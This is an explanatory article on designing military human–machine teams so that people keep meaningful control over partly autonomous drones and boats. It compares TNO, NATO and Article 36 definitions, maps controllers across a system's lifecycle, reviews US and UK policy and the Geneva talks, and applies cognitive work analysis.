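# Designing military human–machine teams for human control in advance and in real time

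## What human control of a military human–machine team means

A military human–machine team consists of one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines that work together over time towards a shared objective. The machines may be drones, ground robots, unmanned vessels, or software that sorts sensor data and proposes plans, and many carry no weapon. A partly autonomous machine does some of its work without a person directing each step, so someone has to decide which choices stay with people, who makes them, and when.

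*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a surveillance drone whose operation plan has it search an area on its own at low altitude. During the flight, the drone comes across civilians who were not accounted for in the plan. Staying low keeps the search thorough but films these people at close range, while climbing gives them more privacy at the expense of the search. A soldier watching the feed can choose either option, and engineering skill alone is not enough to determine which is right.

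The choice of height is a moral decision, meaning one that affects human values such as life, safety, privacy or freedom. As van Diggelen and colleagues define it, the effect may be immediate or several steps later, the values may belong to the decision-maker or to someone else, and holding back or passing the choice to another person also counts as a decision. For example, software that labels radar contacts friendly or hostile doesn't fire weapons, but a commander further down the chain may use force because of the label.

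People exercise real-time control during a situation or immediately before it, for example by sending a drone higher when civilians appear. They exercise prior control earlier, through instructions, limits, design or training. A planner could rule before take-off that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone would keep to that limit during the mission. A controller is any person or body whose decisions shape what the machine does. This includes the soldier who sends the drone higher, the planner who sets the limit, and the official who wrote the requirement that the drone be able to detect people.

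Both kinds of control depend on more than the drone. The planner's limit fails if the image recognition misses civilians under trees, and the soldier's command comes too late if the soldier has three other feeds to watch or if no procedure settles who may change the altitude. The designer therefore has to treat people, machines, procedures, organisation and setting as one sociotechnical system. NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), which came out of a workshop at the alliance's command and control centre, takes the same view of teaming and lists cultural adaptation, system literacy, trust and training as the essentials.

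### Why armed forces want machines that act without constant direction

Remote control would avoid much of the difficulty. Remote operators flew the armed drones that the United States used widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the drones did nothing without an explicit instruction. The drones raised other ethical objections, but van Diggelen and colleagues point out that they did not start the argument over human control, because people made the moral decisions and the machine only carried them out.

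Armed forces have at least three reasons for wanting more than remote control. First, a robot in a tunnel or building may be out of radio contact, and an enemy may jam the signal. Second, cyber operations run at machine speed, and a defence against hypersonic missiles leaves no time for a person to steer it. Third, a swarm of robots would need more remote operators than any force could supply.

In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory argue that real-time supervision may not be feasible where communications fail, where response speeds are too high, where there are too many systems to watch, or where the system and its data are too complex for a person to follow. In such cases, prior or indirect control may be the only option. The conditions that make autonomy attractive are thus largely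 the ones in which a supervisor is least able to help. In the drone case, the soldier can deal with the civilians when they appear if the drone is over open country with a good link, but if the link is jammed, the only control comes from what the planner decided beforehand.

### Two definitions of meaningful human control

As van Diggelen and colleagues use the term, meaningful human control requires that machines make no moral decisions and that people have what they need to make all of them, including time, information and an accurate understanding of the situation.

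The first half excludes arrangements that give a person an impossible task. Their example is an autonomous car that unexpectedly returns full control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver then takes the blame for a design fault without having had a real chance to intervene. This is usually called nominal control, where someone is formally in charge but lacks the time, understanding or means to change the outcome.

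The second half depends on the distinction between making a moral decision and carrying one out. A guided torpedo that hits its target carries out a decision that people made when they launched it. An intelligent naval mine is a harder case, because it explodes when it detects a particular acoustic signature, without anyone having picked out the individual ship. An unmanned vessel ordered to neutralise any contact it classifies as a threat is harder still. In these harder cases, the rule is less absolute than it looks. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that the cases lie on a spectrum with no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting its commands.

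A NATO research group, HFM-330, studied the same subject for four years and produced a looser definition. Under its working description, which Boardman and McNeish reproduce, people have control when they can make informed choices, in sufficient time, that influence AI-based systems to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, now or later. The group built on six dimensions from an earlier NATO team, each of which is a matter of degree: the person's freedom of choice, ability to affect the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what the system will do and how the environment will affect it.

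The two definitions can differ on whether the unmanned vessel is under human control. Suppose a commander has fixed its patrol area and hours, knows its classifier well, and can recall it. This may well count as control under the NATO description, since the commander's choices are informed, timely and effective. It does not count under the TNO definition if the vessel has room to interpret the word "threat", because a machine has then made a decision about life, however good the recall procedure is.

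The NATO and TNO definitions also differ in scope. The NATO description covers any desired or undesired effect, including ordinary military performance. A drone that searches the wrong valley is out of control in this sense even if it violates nobody's values. Boardman and Butcher had earlier distinguished meaningful control, which serves legal and ethical obligations, from effective control, which serves performance. Their description of human control aimed at the best operational outcome, and the HFM-330 wording adds the prevention of undesired effects. The TNO definition covers only moral decisions, but its idea of human values is so broad that this limits it less than one might expect.

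Van Diggelen and colleagues write that the TNO prohibition "precludes any autonomous machine behavior that influences the decision's outcome". Taken literally, this would rule out the software that labels contacts hostile. Yet they accept decision-support systems that assess collateral damage for a commander, so they cannot mean every influence. The prohibition is best read as allowing a machine to inform the choice as long as a person really makes it. Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2024) take a similar view in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, where they say that meaningful human control is not binary and may vary with the setting and with the competence of the people and machines available. Van Diggelen also belonged to the HFM-330 group, so the TNO and NATO approaches are hardly rivals. A designer can use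 the TNO rule to identify the decisions that need a person and the NATO dimensions to judge whether that person is in a position to make them.

### Three principles and a trade-off

From their definition van Diggelen and colleagues draw three principles for design:

1. Control is a core objective in every phase of analysis, design and evaluation.
2. Control concerns every part of the sociotechnical system: people, machines, the interaction between them, and the context.
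3. Control extends over time and over several people, and includes both prior and real-time control.

The first rules out adding control at the end, as a stop button on a finished product, and it rules out a single pass through a checklist, because each evaluation may send the designers back to the analysis. The second makes certifying equipment harder. If control is a relation between people, machine and context, an inspector cannot find it by examining the machine alone, because the same drone may be under control with one crew but not with another.

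The third principle differs most from the usual picture of control, in which a single operator decides whether to fire. Military command already spreads decisions over many people; van Diggelen and colleagues cite a count of 24 stages between the political decision to go to war and the execution of an attack. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, illustrates this with a hypothetical case. An armed drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests authority to strike. The operator is still deliberating when three seconds remain, the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco objects to asking only whether that operator had control. The developers who set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour had time to think, as did the campaign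 planner who allowed it to strike in remote areas even if no one answered its request.

NATO STO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, the HFM-330 group's final report of December 2025, similarly classifies control by when people exercise it (in real time or beforehand), who exercises it (one person or several) and what they act on (directly or indirectly). This similarity is weak evidence because the people involved worked together. The TNO researchers support their principles mainly by argument, with one exploratory study of eight soldiers in a virtual environment. They suggest that the field may still be at an early stage, roughly where safety research was after the first dangerous cars, aircraft and factories.

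Spreading control over time creates a trade-off, because early decisions allow more deliberation but rest on poorer information than late ones. The planner in the drone case can spend an afternoon on the altitude rule, consult a lawyer and ask what residents would accept, but has to guess who will be in the area. The soldier can see who is there, provided that the drone's picture is good enough, but may have only seconds to decide. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend that designers typically have moral decisions made as early as possible and keep real-time control for last-minute adjustments to the plan. How early is possible depends on how well the planner can foresee the mission. A rule about civilians is easy to write in advance if it only has to set the drone's altitude, but much harder if the drone might also find an injured child or an armed man standing in a crowd.

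### Where the phrase came from, and why people dispute it

The term "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a UK organisation that campaigns on harm from weapons. Article 36 published it on 23 April 2013, while hosting the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, according to its *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013).

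Article 36's critique was aimed at British policy. A month earlier, a defence minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would always remain under human control. But the Ministry of Defence's 2011 doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and had said this would be legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. The term "human control" was evidently broad enough to cover both positions. Article 36 observed that a person would always set some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and held that this alone was not sufficient. It therefore called for "meaningful" human control. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said more bluntly that control must at least be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

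The original demand was for meaningful human control over individual attacks, and it had three elements. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the objectives and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but on this account control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration.

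The demand rested on a view of international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The doctrine note treated these rules as a difficult problem for software. Article 36 replied that no formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and that the rules have force because people who could break them choose to comply. On that view, better software does not help. The TNO definition leads to a similar prohibition but allows more control in advance, since a machine may carry out a decision that people made long before.

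Much of the ambiguity that critics complain of arose as the phrase spread. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they wanted control over weapon systems, over a weapon's critical functions, or over each attack. A state can control its weapon systems through procurement rules without controlling each attack. Boardman and McNeish report a more fundamental objection from the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik, shared by several states in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, that the concept has no unifying theory and is too ambiguous to serve as a tool for policy or law.

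Trabucco's Modern War Institute article disputes all three elements. She argues that requiring adequate information adds nothing, because the law of armed conflict already requires it before an attack. She accepts that requiring a positive action counts as control, but says it gives up the advantage of autonomy. Accountability, she argues, comes after the event and does not change how the system behaves. Article 36 would willingly accept the loss described in the second objection. The first objection is sound for weapons but less useful for unarmed systems, because duties that govern attacks give little guidance on how low a surveillance drone may fly over a family's yard.

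Some governments prefer other words. The US Department of Defense uses "appropriate human judgment" in its Directive 3000.09. Trabucco notes that the law of armed conflict does not explicitly require human control, only that weapons and their use comply with existing obligations. A government that reads the law this way has reason to avoid a phrase that sounds like a new duty. The British government opposes systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle", arguing that the right level of control varies with the context and with what each system can do. Boardman and McNeish collect five adjectives and nine nouns from the debate and find no international consensus on a definition. The choice of noun has practical consequences, because a state can argue that a commander meets a requirement of judgement by deciding once to launch a weapon, but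 that decision alone would not meet a requirement of control over individual attacks if the weapon then made several.

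## Listing who controls what at each stage of the system's life

The designer's first task is to list who already has control over the machine and how they can exercise it. The list is a table with a row for each stage of the system's life, naming the controllers at that stage and their means of control. Some means are equipment, such as the soldier's altitude command in the surveillance drone case. Others are a contract clause, a test the drone must pass before a unit may fly it, or a commander's authority to ground it. Without this table, a team can be deployed with a moral decision left unmade because everyone assumed someone else had made it.

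The rows can be the six lifecycle stages that Boardman and McNeish describe: policy and culture, design, testing, training and mission planning, execution, and debrief. They took these stages from the 2024 draft of the HFM-330 group's report. NATO released the final version on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026). At every stage, people make decisions that widen or narrow what later controllers can do.

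### From policy to debrief

Politicians, officials and military leaders make the policy decisions, which influence all the later work. They decide, for example, how widely the rule on human control applies. If it covers every system with AI in it, the requirement writer has to ask how the surveillance drone will behave around civilians, and can cite the rule when someone objects to the cost. Nobody buying the drone has to ask this if the rule covers only weapons. This stage also includes organisational culture. Boardman and McNeish want ways for people to report mistakes and losses of control, because engineers can't correct faults that soldiers don't report.

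Requirement writers, engineers and human-factors specialists, who study how people work with equipment, control the design. They analyse what users need and which laws apply, then divide the work between people and machine. Boardman and McNeish think this stage may have the greatest effect on human involvement. One of the HFM-330 group's model requirements is that a trained person must be able to constrain the system's effects, for example by time, place or permitted action. Suppose the drone's engineers let planners limit where it flies, but not tie its altitude to the presence of people. A planner can then keep the drone out of a village but cannot set it to climb when someone walks out of a house, and later training cannot add that option.

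Umbrello, whom Boardman and McNeish cite, holds that control over design is stricter than control during use, because an operator who can intervene may not understand why the system behaves as it does. The operator may indeed lack that understanding, but the engineer usually knows little about the village or who lives there. Engineers should therefore build limits that later controllers can adjust, rather than try to fix the right altitude permanently.

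Testers and certifiers mostly check a system against its requirements and the law. Boardman and McNeish ask them to assess human control as well, over the full range of intended uses and settings. If the testers try the drone only with a soldier who watches a single feed, their approval doesn't show whether a soldier can control it while watching four. The commander must either keep to one feed per soldier or go beyond what anyone has assessed. The same problem arises when a unit combines systems, because two drones that passed separately may react to each other in ways that neither crew expects. People can then lose control of the combination even though each drone still responds to its own operator.

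Before a mission, trainers prepare the people and planners set the constraints: where the drone may go, for how long, what it does in foreseeable situations, and when it must abort. It is easy to get wrong whom to train. Boardman and McNeish include commanders as well as operators. A commander who has never learned that the image recognition misses people under trees may order a low search over woodland, and the operator cannot make that search safe by watching the screen more carefully.

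During execution, commanders and operators can monitor the drone, intervene, or change how much of its work it does alone. A seemingly routine choice of route can also affect control. If a commander sends the drone behind a ridge and out of radio contact, the soldier can no longer command its altitude. The table should therefore list the choice of route among the means of control.

At the debrief, reviewers ask whether the system worked as its makers intended and whether the procedures around it helped people keep control. Their answers depend on what someone decided to record. If the drone's log keeps the video but not the soldier's commands, the reviewers can see that the drone filmed a family but not whether anyone tried to make it climb. Their findings inform the next revision.

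The stages also overlap. Boardman and McNeish expect that units will sometimes have to redesign and retest a system quickly in the field, when the operation or the setting changes. An engineer who alters a drone's software at a forward base is doing design work during execution, probably without the reviewers who would have checked the same change at the factory. The rows therefore describe kinds of work, and a designer should ask who would do each kind when time is short.

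### Controllers whom the six stages hide

The HFM-330 lifecycle gives the order of the work, but other frameworks are better for identifying the people involved within a stage. In 2020, the United Kingdom submitted a paper called *The human role in autonomous warfare* to the UN's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons. Its diagram, nicknamed the "sunrise", has three layers. The inner layer shows six stages of a weapon's life, including the selection and attack of targets. The middle layer gives example activities, and the outer layer shows wider influences such as regulation and standards. Boardman and McNeish explain that the diagram identifies "touchpoints" where people either exert control or enable it.

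The designer's table should distinguish between exerting control and enabling it. A soldier exerts control by sending the drone higher. A tester enables that control by finding that the altitude command takes nine seconds to work and having it repaired. The risk in the British approach is that a long list of touchpoints looks like a lot of control. Thirty people may each have influenced the drone a little, even though none of them can move it away from the civilians.

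Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum cross three layers of control with three periods. Their governance layer consists of institutions and rules, the sociotechnical layer of people and the way they work, and the technical layer of the machine. Verdiesen (2024) treats the same three perspectives in her doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons. Boardman and McNeish call the framework perhaps the most comprehensive in the research literature and fill its nine cells with examples, including these:

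| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | National AI policy; legal review | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Evaluation of the policy; information for civil society |
| Sociotechnical | Training; division of work between people and machine | Operating procedures; monitoring of compliance | Incident analysis; review of training |
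| Technical | System requirements; checks on training data | Limits for the particular mission; retesting after changes | Use of mission data to retrain the AI |

The grid is good for finding gaps. A ministry might have a strong policy and a well-tested drone but nothing to write in the middle cell, because it has no procedure for deciding who may change the altitude. Designers can also apply the grid at different scales, from a system's whole life to a single operation. Its weakness is that the first column groups policy, design, testing and planning under "before deployment", so it doesn't show when a planner needs a limit that the engineers left out.

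*The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), published by UNIDIR, provides the most useful framework for listing controllers during an operation. It follows military decisions through the strategic, operational and tactical levels and shows how a decision at one level may influence the others. The single word "execution" can cover many stages, and van Diggelen and colleagues cite a chain of 24 behind an attack. An unarmed flight has a similar but shorter chain. A government authorises surveillance of a border region, a headquarters chooses the area and the week, and a unit decides which drone to send. By the time the soldier sees civilians, those decisions have already determined whether another camera is available to do the job from higher up. But a chain that starts with the decision to use force leaves out the people who built the machine.

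AutoPractices' *Toolkit of best practices to strengthen human agency* uses nine stages, and the additional ones are useful. Procurement, operational command and tactical employment each have their own stage. Political and strategic considerations come after testing and training, whereas the HFM-330 lifecycle puts policy at the start. Both placements are right, because politicians set general rules before a system exists and decide later whether to deploy it. The last stage covers review, reuse and retirement. Reuse is easy to overlook. For example, a drone that a ministry bought for open country may end up with a city police unit without anyone having examined its altitude limits for urban use.

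For the surveillance drone, a table that borrows from all of these might begin as follows.

| Stage | Controllers | Means of control | What they cannot yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and culture | Ministers, policy staff, service chiefs | Scope of the rules; protection for people who report faults | Which drones the force will buy |
| Procurement | Requirement writers, purchasing officials | Requirements; contract terms; refusal to buy | How units will use the drone |
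| Design | Engineers, human-factors specialists, AI suppliers | Adjustable limits; detection software; the operator's screen | Where the drone will fly |
| Testing | Testers, certifiers, legal reviewers | Approval, refusal, or conditions on use | How closely missions will resemble the trials |
| Training and planning | Trainers, planners, commanders, legal advisers | Limits on area, time and altitude; abort criteria | Who will be on the ground |
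| Execution | Commander, soldier watching the feed | Launch, route, change of altitude, recall | What the camera misses |
| Debrief | Reviewers, the unit, AI suppliers | Fault reports; new procedures; retraining; withdrawal | What the next mission will be like |
| Reuse or retirement | Purchasing officials, the new user | Transfer, restriction, disposal | What later users will ask of the drone |

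The best way to check the table is to follow one moral decision through it. The planner's altitude limit works only if the engineers made altitude adjustable and gave the drone a way to detect people. They had little reason to provide either capability unless a requirement writer asked for it. If one of these entries is missing, the planner has nominal control at best. Following the decision may also reveal that two people can give the drone contradictory orders, and the designer must resolve that conflict when dividing authority.

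### National rules

Policy or law already fixes some entries, so the designer cannot choose them. In the United States, Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapon systems. As of June 2026, US policy required reviews to ensure that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg News report. The rule therefore applies mainly to design and testing. It does not cover unarmed drones, even when their images guide someone else's attack.

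A presidential memorandum issued that June gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about September, to update the policy. Designers who follow the directive should check the date of the text before copying its terms into the table. The definitions need the same care because they determine which systems go to review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for an update.

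Doctrine can change who controls what even if the directive stays the same. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. As NDTV reported, the doctrine states that a person currently initiates actions, and it envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

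The move from initiating to monitoring changes what happens when the operator does nothing. If the radio fails or the operator is busy with another alert, an attack that a person has to start doesn't happen, but the attack goes ahead if the machine starts it and a person may only stop it. Engineers and planners would have to settle beforehand whatever the operator no longer has time to decide, and the table should show that they have accepted this task.

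A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official was describing present practice and the drafters were writing about the future, so both accounts may be accurate. The drafters warn against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. They acknowledge that AI-enhanced decisions need unambiguous ethical guidelines but supply none. They also hold commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. Responsibility therefore stays in the execution row, even where most of the means of control have moved to earlier rows.

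Automation can also add a means of control. Several targeting experts hope software could compare a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. The Pentagon has reason to want such checks. Weeks before the doctrine's approval, it had announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. If such a check were added, the table would also have to list whoever keeps the map data current as a controller. The check would help only if the person who receives the warning has time to investigate it.

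The doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. An outside company or an allied force could therefore design a targeting tool around a human role that the current doctrine no longer assumes. The designer can't fix this but can ask the customer which edition applies and record the answer.

The US controllers are changing too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to senior leadership. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) described as the military's twelfth combatant command. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for settling the plans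 for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The portfolio manager belongs in the procurement row, and the command may belong in several rows, depending on whether it trains units, directs missions or both. A table for a US system needs a date beside each controller's name, because the entries will soon be outdated.

The UK Ministry of Defence (2021) wrote in a letter that British weapon systems would always operate under human control and that none would be capable of attacking targets without it. The word "capable" makes this a commitment about design as well as use. The ministry's 2022 policy, which Boardman and McNeish quote, requires a clear and consistent account of how people exercise control and where that control ends. This comes close to requiring the designer's table. The policy covers AI-enabled systems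 in defence generally, so the surveillance drone needs a table as much as an armed drone does.

Britain may be reconsidering how much AI should do in targeting. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru, relays a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. This is weak evidence of a policy change, since the item is second-hand and gives the report only one line. Even if the report is accurate, the ministry could claim to have kept its 2021 promise, because a person might still have to approve the attack after a machine chose the target. Whether that person had more than nominal control would depend on how long they had to decide and what the screen showed.

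### Weapons review and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires legal review of new weapons. When a state that has joined the protocol studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewing lawyer can therefore stop a system or attach conditions to it before any soldier uses it.

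Britain has relied heavily on this duty. *It Takes a Village* (2020), a paper on shared responsibility for autonomous weapons, lists the elements of the British position at the UN talks: weapons review, human–machine teaming, and the ability of autonomous systems to follow the rules of engagement. The paper also records that British representatives regarded existing governance structures as sufficient. Review has two limits that make this position hard to accept in full. Lawyers may never review an unarmed drone, although its pictures may lead to an attack. They also review a system at a particular time, and a supplier can change the behaviour of its AI with an update a month later. The designer can deal with the second limit by naming someone who decides whether an update is large enough to need a new review.

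No treaty yet sets a specific standard of human control for autonomous weapons. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon, held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva on 16–20 November 2026 (dates given in advance in Travers 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). They agreed that a group of governmental experts should develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. Anews reported that the experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

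Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument remained open, but acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate such an instrument. Anews noted that 163 states had called for negotiations a month earlier in a resolution of the UN General Assembly's First Committee. The disagreement matters because experts who draft an instrument before its legal status is settled may produce detailed language on human control that states can later decline to be bound by.

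Two years is a short time in weapon design, so a weapon now at the requirements stage could enter service after the experts have finished, under rules that did not exist when the engineers chose its architecture. Strict rules might resemble the Red Cross proposal, which would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict the rest. A team would have less to change under such rules if it can already limit its system by place, time and type of target, and has records of how well its operators predict the system's behaviour. Without those limits, it might have to rebuild the system. The limits are also useful for the unarmed drone, which the Geneva instrument probably won't cover.

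### AI suppliers as controllers

Companies that supply AI have means of control at several stages of the lifecycle, although no stage is named after them. How much control they have depends on the technology. NATO STO distinguishes three generations of AI: algorithms for planning, search and control; deep learning, in which a system learns patterns from examples; and generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

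With a planning algorithm, an engineer can write the drone's altitude rule as a line of code and an official can read it. With deep learning, how well the rule works also depends on training examples that nobody in the unit has seen. If the supplier trained the person-detector mostly on adults standing in daylight, the rule may fail to protect a child lying in grass at dusk. Whoever selected those images has influenced a moral decision, probably without knowing it. With generative AI, a company may have trained the model for many other customers before the ministry made any request. Tsamados and Taddeo, whom Boardman and McNeish cite, consider operator supervision inadequate for complex interactions between people and AI, especially when the AI is a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many uses).

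Updates give the supplier a second means of control. A new version of the person-detector may perform better on average but worse over snow, and an operator who has learned to predict the old version must start again. Boardman and McNeish call for rapid retesting when someone retrains or adapts a system, and close attention to feedback afterwards. The table should therefore record who may install an update, who may refuse it, and whether the unit can go back to the earlier version. If the supplier can change a fielded system remotely without anyone's consent, the supplier also has control during execution.

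The problem grows when a force connects several AI systems. In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that the department was building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to give commanders faster access to information. If different companies supply those agents, no single company can vouch for the whole network's behavior, so someone in the government has to be responsible for it.

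Contracts are a third means of control, because a supplier can refuse to sell its product for certain uses. This led to a public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company whose tools run on the Pentagon's classified networks and have supported operations in Iran. According to NDTV, the company insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

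Anthropic's two reasons lead to different contract terms. Better systems and good test results could answer the argument from reliability, but the argument that people should make the final decision would still hold for a machine that never made a mistake. A contract that bans a use until the system passes an agreed test covers only the reliability argument. A ministry that signs one and later runs into the other objection will feel, with some justification, that the supplier has changed the terms.

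The Pentagon's public statements suggest that the dispute is less about current practice than about who decides future practice. Its official says that people already make the critical decisions, and its doctrine allows fully autonomous systems if speed and adversaries make them necessary. The government has a serious argument for making that decision itself. Ministers and commanders answer for the use of force to legislatures and courts, while a company, whose veto could remove a capability in the middle of an operation, answers mainly to its owners. But the supplier often knows best how its product fails. Engineers in other trades routinely set limits that customers may not exceed, and a bridge-builder can state how heavy a tank the bridge will bear without usurping the army's authority.

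The bridge comparison supports limits based on reliability better than it supports limits based on principle. An independent engineer can check the facts behind a load limit, but the view that a person must always make the final decision is a moral and political position. A ministry that shares this view would do better to put it in its own policy, where it binds every supplier. If the ministry doesn't share it, a contract term may be the only thing that keeps the final decision with a person, and that term lasts only until the ministry finds another supplier.

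The table should list any limit that a supplier's contract places on the system's use before the force comes to depend on the system. The entry should give the exact use excluded, who can lift the exclusion, and who would notice a breach, since the supplier may see little of what happens on a classified network. It should also state what the crew would do if the supplier withdrew its service during a mission.

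## Analysing the mission for decisions that people must make

A table of controllers shows who can influence a machine, but not which moral decisions the mission will involve. A designer who doesn't identify these decisions may give a soldier excellent control over the machine's altitude, and learn too late that the harder decision was whether to film a village at all. The analysis therefore starts with the mission, lists the decisions it will involve, and names a person for each.

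The surveillance drone's flight required one moral decision, but a longer mission requires several. In an invented example, six unarmed uncrewed boats watch a strait for eight hours and try to keep unknown vessels out of a lane that supply ships use. Fishing crews work in the same water. A boat may warn a vessel by radio or loudspeaker, or block it by moving into its path. The boats sometimes lose their link with the control room ashore. A planner prepares the mission, and a commander and two operators run it.

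### Describing the machines and the work

The designer first considers the technology and how well people can predict it. Van Diggelen and colleagues use a NATO classification that includes adaptive systems as well as the preprogrammed and learning systems described earlier. Preprogrammed systems typically respond to the same input in the same way, which makes them easier to control. Adaptive systems model the people and events around them. They cope better with an open world but are harder for users to predict.

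One boat could contain a program that follows a route, a classifier that labels vessels from camera images, and a module that estimates whether an approaching skipper will turn away. The designer should describe each one separately, because a commander who has learned to rely on the route program may wrongly extend that trust to the classifier. Each description should cover what sensor data the part receives, how it builds a picture of the situation and a plan, what goals it pursues, and how it changes with experience.

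The answers also have to cover unfamiliar conditions. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023), a paper in the journal *Ergonomics*, warns that rare combinations of circumstances are hard to train for. The description should therefore list conditions missing from the classifier's training images, such as wooden boats in winter fog.

The next step is to describe the work. For this, van Diggelen and colleagues recommend cognitive work analysis, which sets out what a job demands before anyone decides who or what will do it. Naikar (2011), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, traces the method to Jens Rasmussen's group at Risø, a Danish laboratory that was preparing for nuclear power. In the 1960s the group studied 29 accidents in the nuclear industry and 100 in air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of the accidents, and the errors arose in situations that designers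 had not foreseen. In nearly every case the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system. The method therefore describes the limits within which people must work and leaves them free to choose how to work within them.

It has five parts. One of them, work domain analysis, covers the purposes of the work and its physical and social surroundings. Analysts often draw it as a hierarchy. *Sports Organizations as Complex Systems*, which applied the method to a netball club, lists the levels as functional purpose, values and priority measures, purpose-related functions, object-related processes, and physical objects. In the strait, the loudspeaker is a physical object. It projects sound, which serves the function of warning, which serves the purpose of keeping the lane clear. By tracing these links, analysts can see that the warning depends on the crews hearing it over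 their engines and understanding the language.

Control task analysis then identifies what people or machines must do in recurring situations. Its main tool is the decision ladder, a set of questions that lead from noticing something to acting on it. Naikar reproduces a ladder for an uncrewed maritime surveillance aircraft. Some of its questions are factual, such as where the aircraft is and whether anything threatens its safety. Others concern goals, such as whether the chosen goal is to reach the destination safely or efficiently. An analyst looking for moral decisions should pay most attention to the questions about goals, because choosing between goals often means choosing between values.

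Strategies analysis examines different ways of doing the same task. A boat could identify a vessel from its transponder signal, by calling it on the radio, or by approaching with a camera. The camera may identify the vessel most reliably, but it also films people at work, so this seemingly technical choice affects their privacy.

The analyst asks who could do each part only in social organisation and cooperation analysis. Naikar lists six criteria: competence, access to information or to the means of action, the need to limit coordination, workload, safety and reliability, and compliance with rules. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* counts the machine's original designers and the people who program it during planning among the possible actors, so the analysis can include prior control. The last part of the analysis, worker competencies analysis, considers human abilities and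 limits. For example, an operator may judge a skipper's intentions well in the first hour but badly in the seventh.

Before the method can serve human control, it needs a rule that reserves moral decisions for people. The method deliberately leaves open who does what, and *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* argues that in unpredictable settings tasks may need to move between people and machines, depending on which is better placed at the time. The paper leaves the ethical debate aside. Under the TNO definition of meaningful human control, a moral decision may not move to a machine, even if the machine is better placed to make it. The analyst can enter this rule under compliance and let the rest of the work move freely.

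Evidence for the method is strongest for displays. In controlled experiments, people generally performed better on complex or unusual tasks with displays designed on its principles than with existing displays, and no worse on simple tasks. Its value for designing teams is less certain. Naikar and colleagues used it to design the crew of an Australian airborne early warning aircraft before the aircraft was built. The air force adopted the design. The analysis also led to changes in the aircraft's specifications, which cost nothing because the government had not yet signed the contract. But Naikar acknowledges having no empirical evidence that the crew design was effective, or better than one another technique would have produced, and describes the method as hard to learn and to perform well. Its practical advantage is that designers can use it at the requirements stage, when there is no working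 system to observe.
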